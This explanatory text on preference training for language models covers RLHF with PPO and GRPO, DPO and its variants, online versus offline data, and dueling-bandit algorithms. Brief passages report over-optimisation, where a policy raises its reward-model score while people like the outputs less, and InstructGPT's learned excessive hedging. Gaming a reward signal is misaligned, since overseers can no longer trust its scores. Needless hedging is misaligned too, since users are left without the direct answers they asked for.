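Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of output the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable, and it stops the policy from settling on one way of answering. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without the penalty, the best policy always produces the single highest-scoring output.

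A prompt with only two possible outputs shows how β controls this. Suppose the reference model produces each half the time, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 1, it produces the first output 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With β at 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it produces the first output about 22,000 times as often as the second, even though 27% of people prefer the second.

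A low β is also risky because the reward model only approximates human preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty far enough, the reward model's scores kept rising but their annotators liked the summaries less. This problem is called over-optimisation.

The penalty doesn't preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation during preference training. Ouyang and colleagues tried a larger β, but this lowered the reward and never fully restored the lost ability. They got better results by mixing in some ordinary pretraining, in which the model predicts text from its original training data. This removed most of the losses, and annotators liked the outputs just as much.

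### How the policy learns from a score

The reward model scores a finished output, but the policy produced that output through a series of random choices of tokens. A developer can't simply calculate how a small change to each weight would have changed the score, because the sampled words don't vary smoothly with the weights. Policy-gradient methods use trial and error instead. The simplest is REINFORCE, from 1992, which changes the weights in proportion to

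(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

R is the output's score after the penalty, and b is a baseline, a typical score to compare it with. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the output more likely. The update makes the output more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The baseline b for each answer can be the average score of the other three. For the first answer this is 0.67, so R − b is 1.33 and the answer becomes more likely. For the second, the baseline is 1.0, equal to its score, so the answer causes no change. The last two each have a baseline of 1.17, so R − b is −0.67 and they become less likely.

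Without a baseline, all four answers would count as successes because all four scores are positive. The policy would still improve on average, since the best answer is reinforced most strongly, but the updates would be much noisier. With a baseline, the arbitrary zero of the reward scale also doesn't matter, because a constant added to every score cancels out of R − b.

### PPO and its simpler rivals

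Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more elaborate method that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced for reinforcement learning in general. PPO treats each token as a separate decision. A second network, the value network, predicts the final reward from the unfinished output, which gives every token its own baseline. If the prediction drops just after the policy writes a wrong name, PPO penalises that token more heavily.

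PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. To save computation, it makes several updates from one batch of outputs, but the first update changes the policy, so the outputs are then slightly out of date. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its old one. Once the ratio has moved in the favoured direction beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. This rule, called clipping, removes the incentive to change the policy sharply because of a few samples that happened to score well.

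This training takes a lot of memory and computation. PPO may need four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Training Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that language models don't need most of this machinery. Researchers designed PPO for programs that start out knowing nothing, where one bad update can ruin the training. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible text and gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step, so its updates are much steadier. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. The reward model also scores only complete outputs, so they saw little point in treating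 each token as a separate decision. They compared PPO with REINFORCE, using a running average of past scores as the baseline, and with RLOO, which uses the average of the other samples. The win rates below are against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
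| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The table probably makes PPO look worse than it is. PPO's answers in the Llama dialogue test averaged about 17 tokens, against 61 for RLOO, which suggests the run went wrong. RLOO also learned from four samples per prompt. On the summaries, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by only three points, and no human checked GPT-4's judgments. Still, a method that does at least as well as PPO without a value network is an easy choice.

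Most developers who have recently published their methods made a similar choice by using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It scores a group of outputs for each prompt and uses the group's average as the baseline, so it needs no value network, though it usually keeps PPO's clipping. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses 128 prompts per step with 16 outputs each, and all 2,048 outputs go into a single update, so they always come from the current version of the model.

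### What the early systems achieved

The Reddit summaries gave the first strong evidence that the two stages work on a language task people care about. Stiennon and colleagues' small model beat a supervised model ten times its size, and people preferred their larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time after adjusting for length. Annotators gave 45% of the larger model's summaries the highest mark, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. The larger model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, though it had trained only on Reddit posts.

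Labelling the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers couldn't afford to have people spend as long writing good summaries for supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore showed that adding comparisons helps, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of annotators' time than writing example summaries.

InstructGPT applied the method to whatever customers asked for, including stories, brainstorming and answers to questions. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had learned only to predict text. They used about 13,000 prompts with written answers for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which needs no labels. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs, so the 33,000 prompts would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

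Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Annotators who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly.

InstructGPT was also trained on the written answers, so comparing it with GPT-3 overstates the effect of preference training. A fairer comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, against which InstructGPT's win rate was 73%. That is still a large gain, given that the final training run used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

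InstructGPT also learned behavior its developers didn't want, such as excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, so the reward model learned to score hedged answers highly and the policy learned to produce them.

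### Alongside rewards that a program can check

Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on rewards that need no human judgment. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and the result can replace the reward model's score in the same policy-gradient update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends these rewards wherever possible because they cost almost nothing, always give the same result, and are harder for a policy to exploit than a learned score. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers or written marking criteria is a standard stage of training.

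Training on problems with checkable answers can produce large gains. The Chinese company Alibaba trained the largest of its Qwen3 models on just 3,995 such problems. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as 70.1% before this training and 85.1% after it. A few thousand preference labels would be unlikely to produce the same gain, because people often can't tell which of two long proofs is right.

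But no program can check whether an explanation is clear or a story is good, so many developers still train on preferences too. Qwen3 had a later stage of reinforcement learning that covered more than 20 kinds of task, and one of its three types of reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia followed a similar order, training the model first on checkable tasks, then on software engineering, and then on human feedback to improve how it follows instructions and interacts with users. The open models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 use the opposite order. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), they learn from preference pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, before they train on checkable tasks.

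A developer with a narrow enough product can do without preferences. For its coding model Mellum 2, JetBrains used only prompts whose answers a program could check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoided training a reward model whose noise might outweigh the useful signal.

It seems a model can be trained on both mathematics and chat prompts without getting worse at either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports an experiment that used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score answers to both. Adding the chat prompts kept the gains in mathematics and raised the score on ArenaHard, a test judged by an AI, by 10.8 points.

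The reward model has changed more than the overall method. Several developers have replaced the network that outputs one number with a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two possible replies, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each reply, then rates both and picks the better one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which such models performed better on unfamiliar outputs than Bradley–Terry reward models did, which makes it harder for the policy to get high scores for bad outputs. Nvidia still trains its generative reward models on human choices, including HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena, but it uses reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts close to the human ones.

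These judges make scoring slower, particularly when they compare outputs in pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of outputs for a prompt, so 16 outputs would require 120 comparisons. For its later model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia compared each output with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4, which would reduce the 120 comparisons to 16.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in reducing the role of human labels. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described checkable rewards for mathematics and code alongside a learned reward model for tasks such as creative writing. For V4, the company dropped reward models that output a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the policy now judges outputs itself using written criteria, and that reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of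 human annotations, but it doesn't say how many or compare the result with training on a larger set of human labels. Nvidia was still collecting new preference data for the Nemotron 3.5 models it described in October 2026.

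## Can the separate reward model be left out?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, under the usual objective, each set of reward scores has one best policy. A developer can therefore fit the policy to people's choices as they would otherwise fit a reward model.

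### From scores to probabilities and back

The derivation starts from the same objective as before, the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Whatever the scores r are, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the reweighting from the previous section. Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible output, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, you can rewrite the objective for one prompt as

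β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

The formula doesn't give the developer a usable policy, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible outputs of just 20 tokens. The standard method therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach π* by trial and error.

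Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the score instead. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the ratio of two probabilities for each output, and a language model can compute the probability of any given text. Replacing the unknown π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l:

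loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. The earlier prompt with two possible outputs provides a check. The reference model produced each half the time, their scores were 1.2 and 0.2, and with β at 1 the best policy produced them 73% and 27% of the time. The implied scores are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, which differ by 1, as the original scores do.

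### What training does with one pair

Suppose β is 0.1. Since training began, the winner's log-probability has risen by 5 relative to the reference model, and the loser's has fallen by 5. The margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1, so the policy implies a 73% chance that a person prefers the winner, and the loss is 0.31. A rise of 5 makes the winner 148 times as likely as before, but if the output is 100 tokens long, each token only needs to become about 5% more likely.

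Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. As in reward-model training, the push is stronger when the label is more surprising. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO takes much less compute than PPO because it needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training.

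DPO also worked at least as well as PPO in the original experiments. One task was to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the classifier. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summary above the human-written one 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

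The dialogue results provide less evidence about PPO because Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model to compare with. They tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find any setting in which it beat the base model. All their models had 6 billion parameters or fewer.

### What the loss doesn't control

In theory, DPO and reward-model training lead to the same policy. But the DPO loss depends only on the outputs in the dataset, and only on how the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's.

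*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible outputs in which the data compare only the first two. A policy that produces the three outputs 73%, 27% and 0% of the time has the right ratio between the first two, and so does one that produces them 0.73%, 0.27% and 99% of the time. The loss is the same for both policies, although the second nearly always produces an output nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning would treat them differently, because the second policy would generate the third output, the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would apply to it. More generally, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), every solution of the standard method also solves DPO's problem, but DPO's problem has additional solutions.

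Raheja and Pochhi describe a partial remedy called HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on outputs that the policy generates during training. HyPO needs no extra labels, but generating these outputs loses some of DPO's efficiency.

The same freedom allows the winner to become less likely. In the worked example, the margin would still be 1 if the winner's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the loser's by 15. Reducing the loss this way is often easier, because a winner with a probability of 1% can gain at most 4.6 in log-probability before it reaches certainty, while the loser's log-probability can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the loser's probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the winner.

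In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied where the lost probability goes. They trained small models to give one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

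The cause is how a language model represents words. It chooses the next token by comparing an internal list of numbers with a similar list for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal list towards the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Both words express disagreement, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the result may be closer to "Yes" than to "No".

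This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two outputs the model represented most similarly prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the winner's probability, helped less. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead weakens the loser's part of the loss, but this makes the policy worse at telling winners from losers.

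So the best remedy is probably better data. Two nearly identical outputs make a poor preference pair for DPO, even if the label is correct.

### When all the labels agree

If the labels always favour output A over output B, the gap between the two outputs' scores grows without limit, as it can in a reward model. In the limit, the best policy never produces B, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect.

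Unanimous labels are common in preference data because most pairs have only one label. Even if a pair has three labels and 80% of people prefer A, all three will favour A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise a reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still works. DPO has no reward model to regularise. Stopping training early helps, but the loss doesn't limit how far the policy moves when labels are unanimous.

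Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the chance that people prefer the policy's output, rather than a score that can grow without limit. The KL penalty stays. The resulting loss for each pair is

loss = ( log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target is 1/0.2 = 5. The loss is zero when the winner has gained 5 in log-probability relative to the loser, and any further gain increases the loss. The gap in the DPO example was 10, so IPO would narrow it.

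Suppose there are two outputs, the reference model produces each half the time, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's best policy produces the first output 100% of the time for any β. IPO's best policy produces it 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1, so the developer can still use β to choose how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four options. IPO's fixed target may also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's loss can reach zero while the policy still produces the loser more often than the winner. With a target of 5, this happens whenever the reference model was more than 148 times as likely to produce the loser as the winner. Such ratios are common between texts of different lengths, since each extra token lowers a text's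 probability.

### Learning from single outputs

DPO also can't use feedback on single outputs, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

In DPO, the winner's reference point is the loser. KTO has no loser, so it uses the policy's average drift from the reference model, z₀. With the default settings, the loss is

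for a good output: 1 − σ(β(log(π/π_ref) − z₀))

for a bad output: 1 − σ(β(z₀ − log(π/π_ref)))

If the policy makes good outputs more likely in a crude way, such as by always writing in the same style, z₀ also rises and the loss hardly changes. To reduce the loss substantially, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good outputs from its usual ones. Computing z₀ exactly would require generating new outputs, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts in the training batch with outputs for other prompts.

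To train with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into good and bad examples, which discards the information about which output beat which. KTO still matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they kept only one output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a DPO model trained on the full data. The margin of error was nearly four points either way, so the two were about equal.

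KTO may do well partly because it learns little from outputs whose probability is already very far from the reference point. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs it gets most wrong, and some of those are mislabelled. If about one InstructGPT label in six is wrong, as the simple calculation earlier suggested, KTO's behaviour is a real advantage. But KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

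In these tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that preference training with either method gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over supervised fine-tuning alone. They suspected that better base models, or fine-tuning data less similar to the preference data, would have left more room for improvement.

### Old pairs or fresh outputs?

The loss and the source of the training pairs are separate choices. DPO normally uses offline data, while PPO trains on outputs from the current policy. To find out how much the source matters, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss fixed and varied only where the outputs came from in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

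The experiments used four datasets of human preferences, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges, relabelling every pair in each dataset and later evaluating the results. The offline method trained a policy on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, had that model label new pairs generated by the policy, and trained the policy on the new pairs with the same loss.

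Both methods therefore started from the same labels, and the online method got no new information from the simulated judge. Even so, at the same KL divergence from the starting model, online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap.

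One possible explanation for the online method's advantage was that it trains on a wider range of outputs. To test this, the researchers saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This barely helped, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it closed most of the gap. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs can come from a slightly older version of the policy, as long as they are used at roughly the right stage of training.

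Tang and colleagues also tested whether the offline outputs were too poor to learn from. They replaced them with outputs from a fully trained online policy, but the new policy ended up only slightly better than the starting model and much worse than the policy that had generated its training data.

Online training's advantage shrank only slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The advantage also wasn't specific to losses that compare a winner with a loser, since online training still did better on most of the datasets when the policy was simply fine-tuned on the winners. With this fine-tuning, though, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so a wider range of outputs may have mattered more there.

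A policy trained with DPO or IPO can act as a classifier, since its implied scores predict which output in a pair people will prefer. The offline policies classified 60–70% of the training pairs correctly. The online policies stayed below 50%, yet they produced better outputs. Among the offline policies, higher classification accuracy didn't correlate with better outputs.

Offline training probably improves the outputs only indirectly. It made the winners in the dataset less likely and the losers even less likely, which separates the pairs without determining what the policy will write instead. Online training compares outputs that the policy is currently likely to produce, so each update changes what it writes. The data experiments fit this explanation, since the offline method did best when at least one output in each pair came from the starting model, and making the two outputs more different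 in quality didn't help by itself.

The models were small by current standards, and no people judged the outputs. The experiment is strong evidence that the source of the outputs matters, but weak evidence of how much it matters for a large modern model.

### Evidence since 2024

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) found the same split between classifying and writing on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As DPO moved the policy further from the reference model, the policy's accuracy at classifying new pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With the reinforcement learning method GRPO, the reward and the win rate both rose throughout the run.

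But DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence before its decline began. Tang and colleagues had found the opposite. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues used one loss for both methods, while *Ultra-DPO* compared two different algorithms on one dataset. Still, the newer result suggests that DPO is a good choice for a small adjustment to a model. Accuracy on pairs will keep improving after the model's outputs have started to get worse, so it's better to decide when to stop training by comparing outputs.

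*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* also reports that PPO beat DPO on the Anthropic data, with GPT-4 as the judge. It attributes DPO's weakness to the mismatch between the dataset's outputs and the policy's own.

A developer can reduce this mismatch without going back to PPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, iterative DPO. The developer first trains a preference model on the human labels. The current policy then generates several responses to each prompt, and the preference model picks the best and worst. The developer trains the policy on those pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats. This avoids reinforcement learning but brings back a separate model to judge the outputs. That model seems worth having, because it classified newly generated outputs more accurately than the DPO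 policy's implied scores did.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the length of the cycle as a setting, measured in training steps between updates to the model that generates the outputs. Training is offline if that model never changes and fully online if it is updated after every step. Values in between are practical because DPO can learn from slightly old outputs, and generating outputs in large batches is simpler than generating them in step with training.

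According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), however, iterative DPO can become unstable over many rounds, especially when the labels are noisy or the developer keeps replacing the reference model with the latest policy. Each replacement resets the KL penalty, so the policy can drift far from the original model in small steps.

Developers of open models haven't settled on whether to use a separate reward model. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO on pairs of outputs from two other models, although Tang and colleagues got their worst results when neither output came from the starting model. But Olmo 3 was later trained on checkable tasks too, so it doesn't rely on DPO alone. Olmo 3 and models trained with reward models, such as Qwen3, also differ in size, data and every other stage of training, so comparing their scores can't show which method is better.

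Liu and colleagues conclude from the statistical theory that a separate reward model is better when labels are scarce or the assumptions about people's preferences may be wrong. They think DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent those preferences well. The experiments suggest that the choice also depends on whether the developer has the resources to generate and judge new outputs during training. If not, DPO on existing pairs is a reasonable choice for a short run.

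## What is a dueling bandit, and how does it decide what to compare?

Every label takes time or money, so it matters which two outputs a person compares. Learning theorists study this choice as the dueling-bandit problem, in which an algorithm searches for the best of several options using only noisy feedback about which option won each comparison.

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Truong's lecture slides *Preference Optimization via Dueling Bandits* describe the ordinary bandit problem, in which a player at a row of slot machines decides which ones to play, how often and in what order, to win as much as possible. Suppose machine A has paid out on six of ten plays and machine B on one of two. Playing A again is exploitation, because it uses what the player knows. Playing B is exploration, because two plays reveal very little and B may be the better machine.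 A player who only exploits can get stuck on a poor machine, while one who only explores keeps putting money into machines that have already proved bad.

### Learning from clicks

In a dueling bandit, the player chooses two machines at a time and learns only which one did better. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) considers a search engine that needs to find its best ranking function, the formula that orders the results, but can't observe how satisfied a user is. Counting clicks is misleading, because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. The engine can instead interleave the results of two ranking functions in a single list. The user's clicks then indicate which function's results they preferred, without giving either function a score.

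*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, also 2009) considers a fixed list of K options. Its example is an intranet search system that comes with several ranking functions and has to find the one that suits a new customer. The customer's employees use the system while it learns, so each trial of a bad function gives someone bad results.

To measure this cost, they defined the gap between two options b and b′ as

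ε(b, b′) = P(b beats b′) − 1/2

If b wins 60% of the time, the gap is 0.1. Regret is the total shortfall of the options shown compared with always showing the best one, b*. There are two versions, and each comparison adds

strong regret: ε(b*, b) + ε(b*, b′)

weak regret: the smaller of ε(b*, b) and ε(b*, b′)

Suppose the best function beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time. Comparing A with B adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the strong regret and 0.1 to the weak regret. Comparing the best function with A adds 0.1 to the strong regret and nothing to the weak regret. To add no strong regret, the algorithm must compare the best function with itself, which for a search engine means using that function alone. This comparison provides no new information, so the algorithm should make it only after identifying the best function with high confidence.

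Yue and colleagues made three assumptions about people's choices. The options have a total order, so that a higher option beats a lower one more than half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if i ranks above j and j above k, the gap between i and k is at least as large as either of the smaller steps:

ε(i, k) ≥ max(ε(i, j), ε(j, k))

The stochastic triangle inequality says that the gap also can't exceed the two steps combined:

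ε(i, k) ≤ ε(i, j) + ε(j, k)

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three. In the earlier example with win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%, the gaps are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.38. The third gap is larger than either of the first two and smaller than their sum, 0.46.

### Interleaved Filter

The Interleaved Filter algorithm starts with a randomly chosen champion and repeatedly compares it with each remaining rival in turn. For each rival, it records the share of comparisons the champion has won, with a margin of error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

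If the champion's share is above one half by more than the margin, the algorithm drops that rival. If it is below one half by more than the margin, the rival becomes the new champion and all counts restart from zero. When only one option is left, the algorithm uses it for the rest of the run.

When a champion loses its place, an improved version of the algorithm also drops every rival that was behind the old champion at that moment, even if the difference was within the margin of error. Strong transitivity justifies this. A rival better than the new champion should have beaten the old champion at least as often as the new one did, so it is unlikely to have been behind.

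The number of comparisons needed to separate two options grows with 1/ε², because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. After n comparisons between closely matched options, the observed share of wins is typically off by about 0.5/√n. With 100 comparisons, that is five percentage points, so a true 60–40 split is two typical errors away from even. A 52–48 split is only two points from even, so the typical error must fall to one point to give the same separation. That takes 2,500 comparisons, 25 times as many for a gap one-fifth the size.

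Interleaved Filter needs much more certainty than this because it uses its final choice for the rest of the run. After n comparisons, its margin is √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ = 1/(TK²), K is the number of options and T is the total number of comparisons in the run. With five options and a run of 100,000 comparisons, log(1/δ) is 14.7. If the observed shares equal the true ones, the algorithm needs about 1,500 comparisons to settle the 60–40 match and about 37,000 to settle the 52–48 match.

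The regret doesn't grow as fast as the number of comparisons. A match takes about 1/ε² comparisons, each of which costs about ε, so the whole match costs about 1/ε. The 52–48 match therefore takes 25 times as many comparisons but causes only five times as much regret. With pruning, the expected number of matches is proportional to K, which gives an expected regret of order

(K / ε₁₂) · log T

Here ε₁₂ is the gap between the best option and the second best. Strong transitivity makes it the smallest gap between the best option and any other, so it determines the worst-case bound. The log T factor arises because a longer run requires more certainty, but it only doubles when the number of comparisons goes from 10,000 to 100 million. Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor. Without pruning, the bound for their algorithm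 is worse by a factor of log K.

A knockout tournament would also find the best option, but it might need tens of thousands of comparisons to separate two poor options that are almost equal. Interleaved Filter avoids this because the good options face the same champion during the same round, so one of them soon replaces a poor champion. Each new champion is, at worst, a random pick from the options better than the last one, so even a run that starts with the worst of 64 options averages only about six champions.

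### Choosing both contestants

Interleaved Filter needs to know the length of the run in advance, and it assumes that the options have a total order. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) checked that assumption on 64 ranking functions from a standard search dataset. The chance of a total order fell rapidly as they drew larger subsets of these functions, because more of the subsets contained a cycle. But at every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time.

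Their algorithm, relative upper confidence bound, needs only a Condorcet winner and can run indefinitely. For every pair of options, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the chance that one beats the other:

observed share of wins + √(α · log t / n)

Here n is the number of times the algorithm has compared the pair, t is the number of comparisons so far, and α is a setting, 0.51 in the experiments. An option can be champion only if its optimistic estimate against every other option is at least one half. The algorithm picks the champion at random from these options, favouring its current best guess if it has one. The challenger is the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion.

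Suppose the algorithm has made 10,000 comparisons. Rival A has won 400 of its 1,000 comparisons with the champion, and rival B has won 40 of 100. Both have won 40%, but A's optimistic estimate is 47% and B's is 62%, so B is the challenger. The champion's estimate against itself is fixed at 50%, so the algorithm compares the champion with itself only when every rival's estimate has fallen below 50%, as A's already has.

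Zoghi and colleagues proved that, after a fixed initial amount, their algorithm's regret grows only as K log T, where K is the number of options and T is the number of comparisons. This growth depends on the number of options rather than the number of possible pairs, which is 2,016 for 64 options. In simulations with 16, 32 and 64 ranking functions, the algorithm's average regret after 4.5 million comparisons was less than half that of the best earlier method they tested. A search engine can realistically collect millions of comparisons, but very few developers could pay for that many labels.

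In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) replaced most of the optimism with random draws. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over what might be true, draws one possibility from it and acts as if that possibility were correct. When little is known about an option, it sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying it. As evidence accumulates, the draws settle near the true value.

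For each pair of options, double Thompson sampling keeps a distribution over the chance that the first beats the second. If the first has won six of ten comparisons, a value drawn from that distribution falls below one half 27% of the time. If it has won 600 of 1,000, this almost never happens. The algorithm draws a value for every pair and chooses as champion the option that beats the most others in that draw. It then draws a new value for each rival's chance of beating the champion and picks the rival with the highest value. As before, the champion's value against itself is one half, so it is compared with itself when every rival's value is below one half.

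An algorithm that relies on random draws alone can get stuck on the wrong option. In Wu and Liu's example, the best option beats every other option 50.1% of the time, while a second option loses narrowly to the best but beats all the rest every time. The second option will usually win the most matches in a draw, so the algorithm could keep choosing it as champion. Wu and Liu therefore use confidence bounds to exclude options unlikely to be the winner. They also exclude challengers that have already beaten the champion convincingly, since comparing the two again would reveal little.

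In simulations with five ranking functions from Microsoft search data, double Thompson sampling had much less regret than relative upper confidence bound and most other algorithms. It also performed well when results arrived late and in batches, as they usually do in practice.

### When the best option depends on the situation

These algorithms look for one option that is best for everyone, but the best ranking function may depend on the user or the query. In a contextual dueling bandit, the algorithm sees some information, called the context, before it picks two options to compare. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) were the first to study this version, in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. The goal is to find a good policy, a rule that chooses an option for each context.

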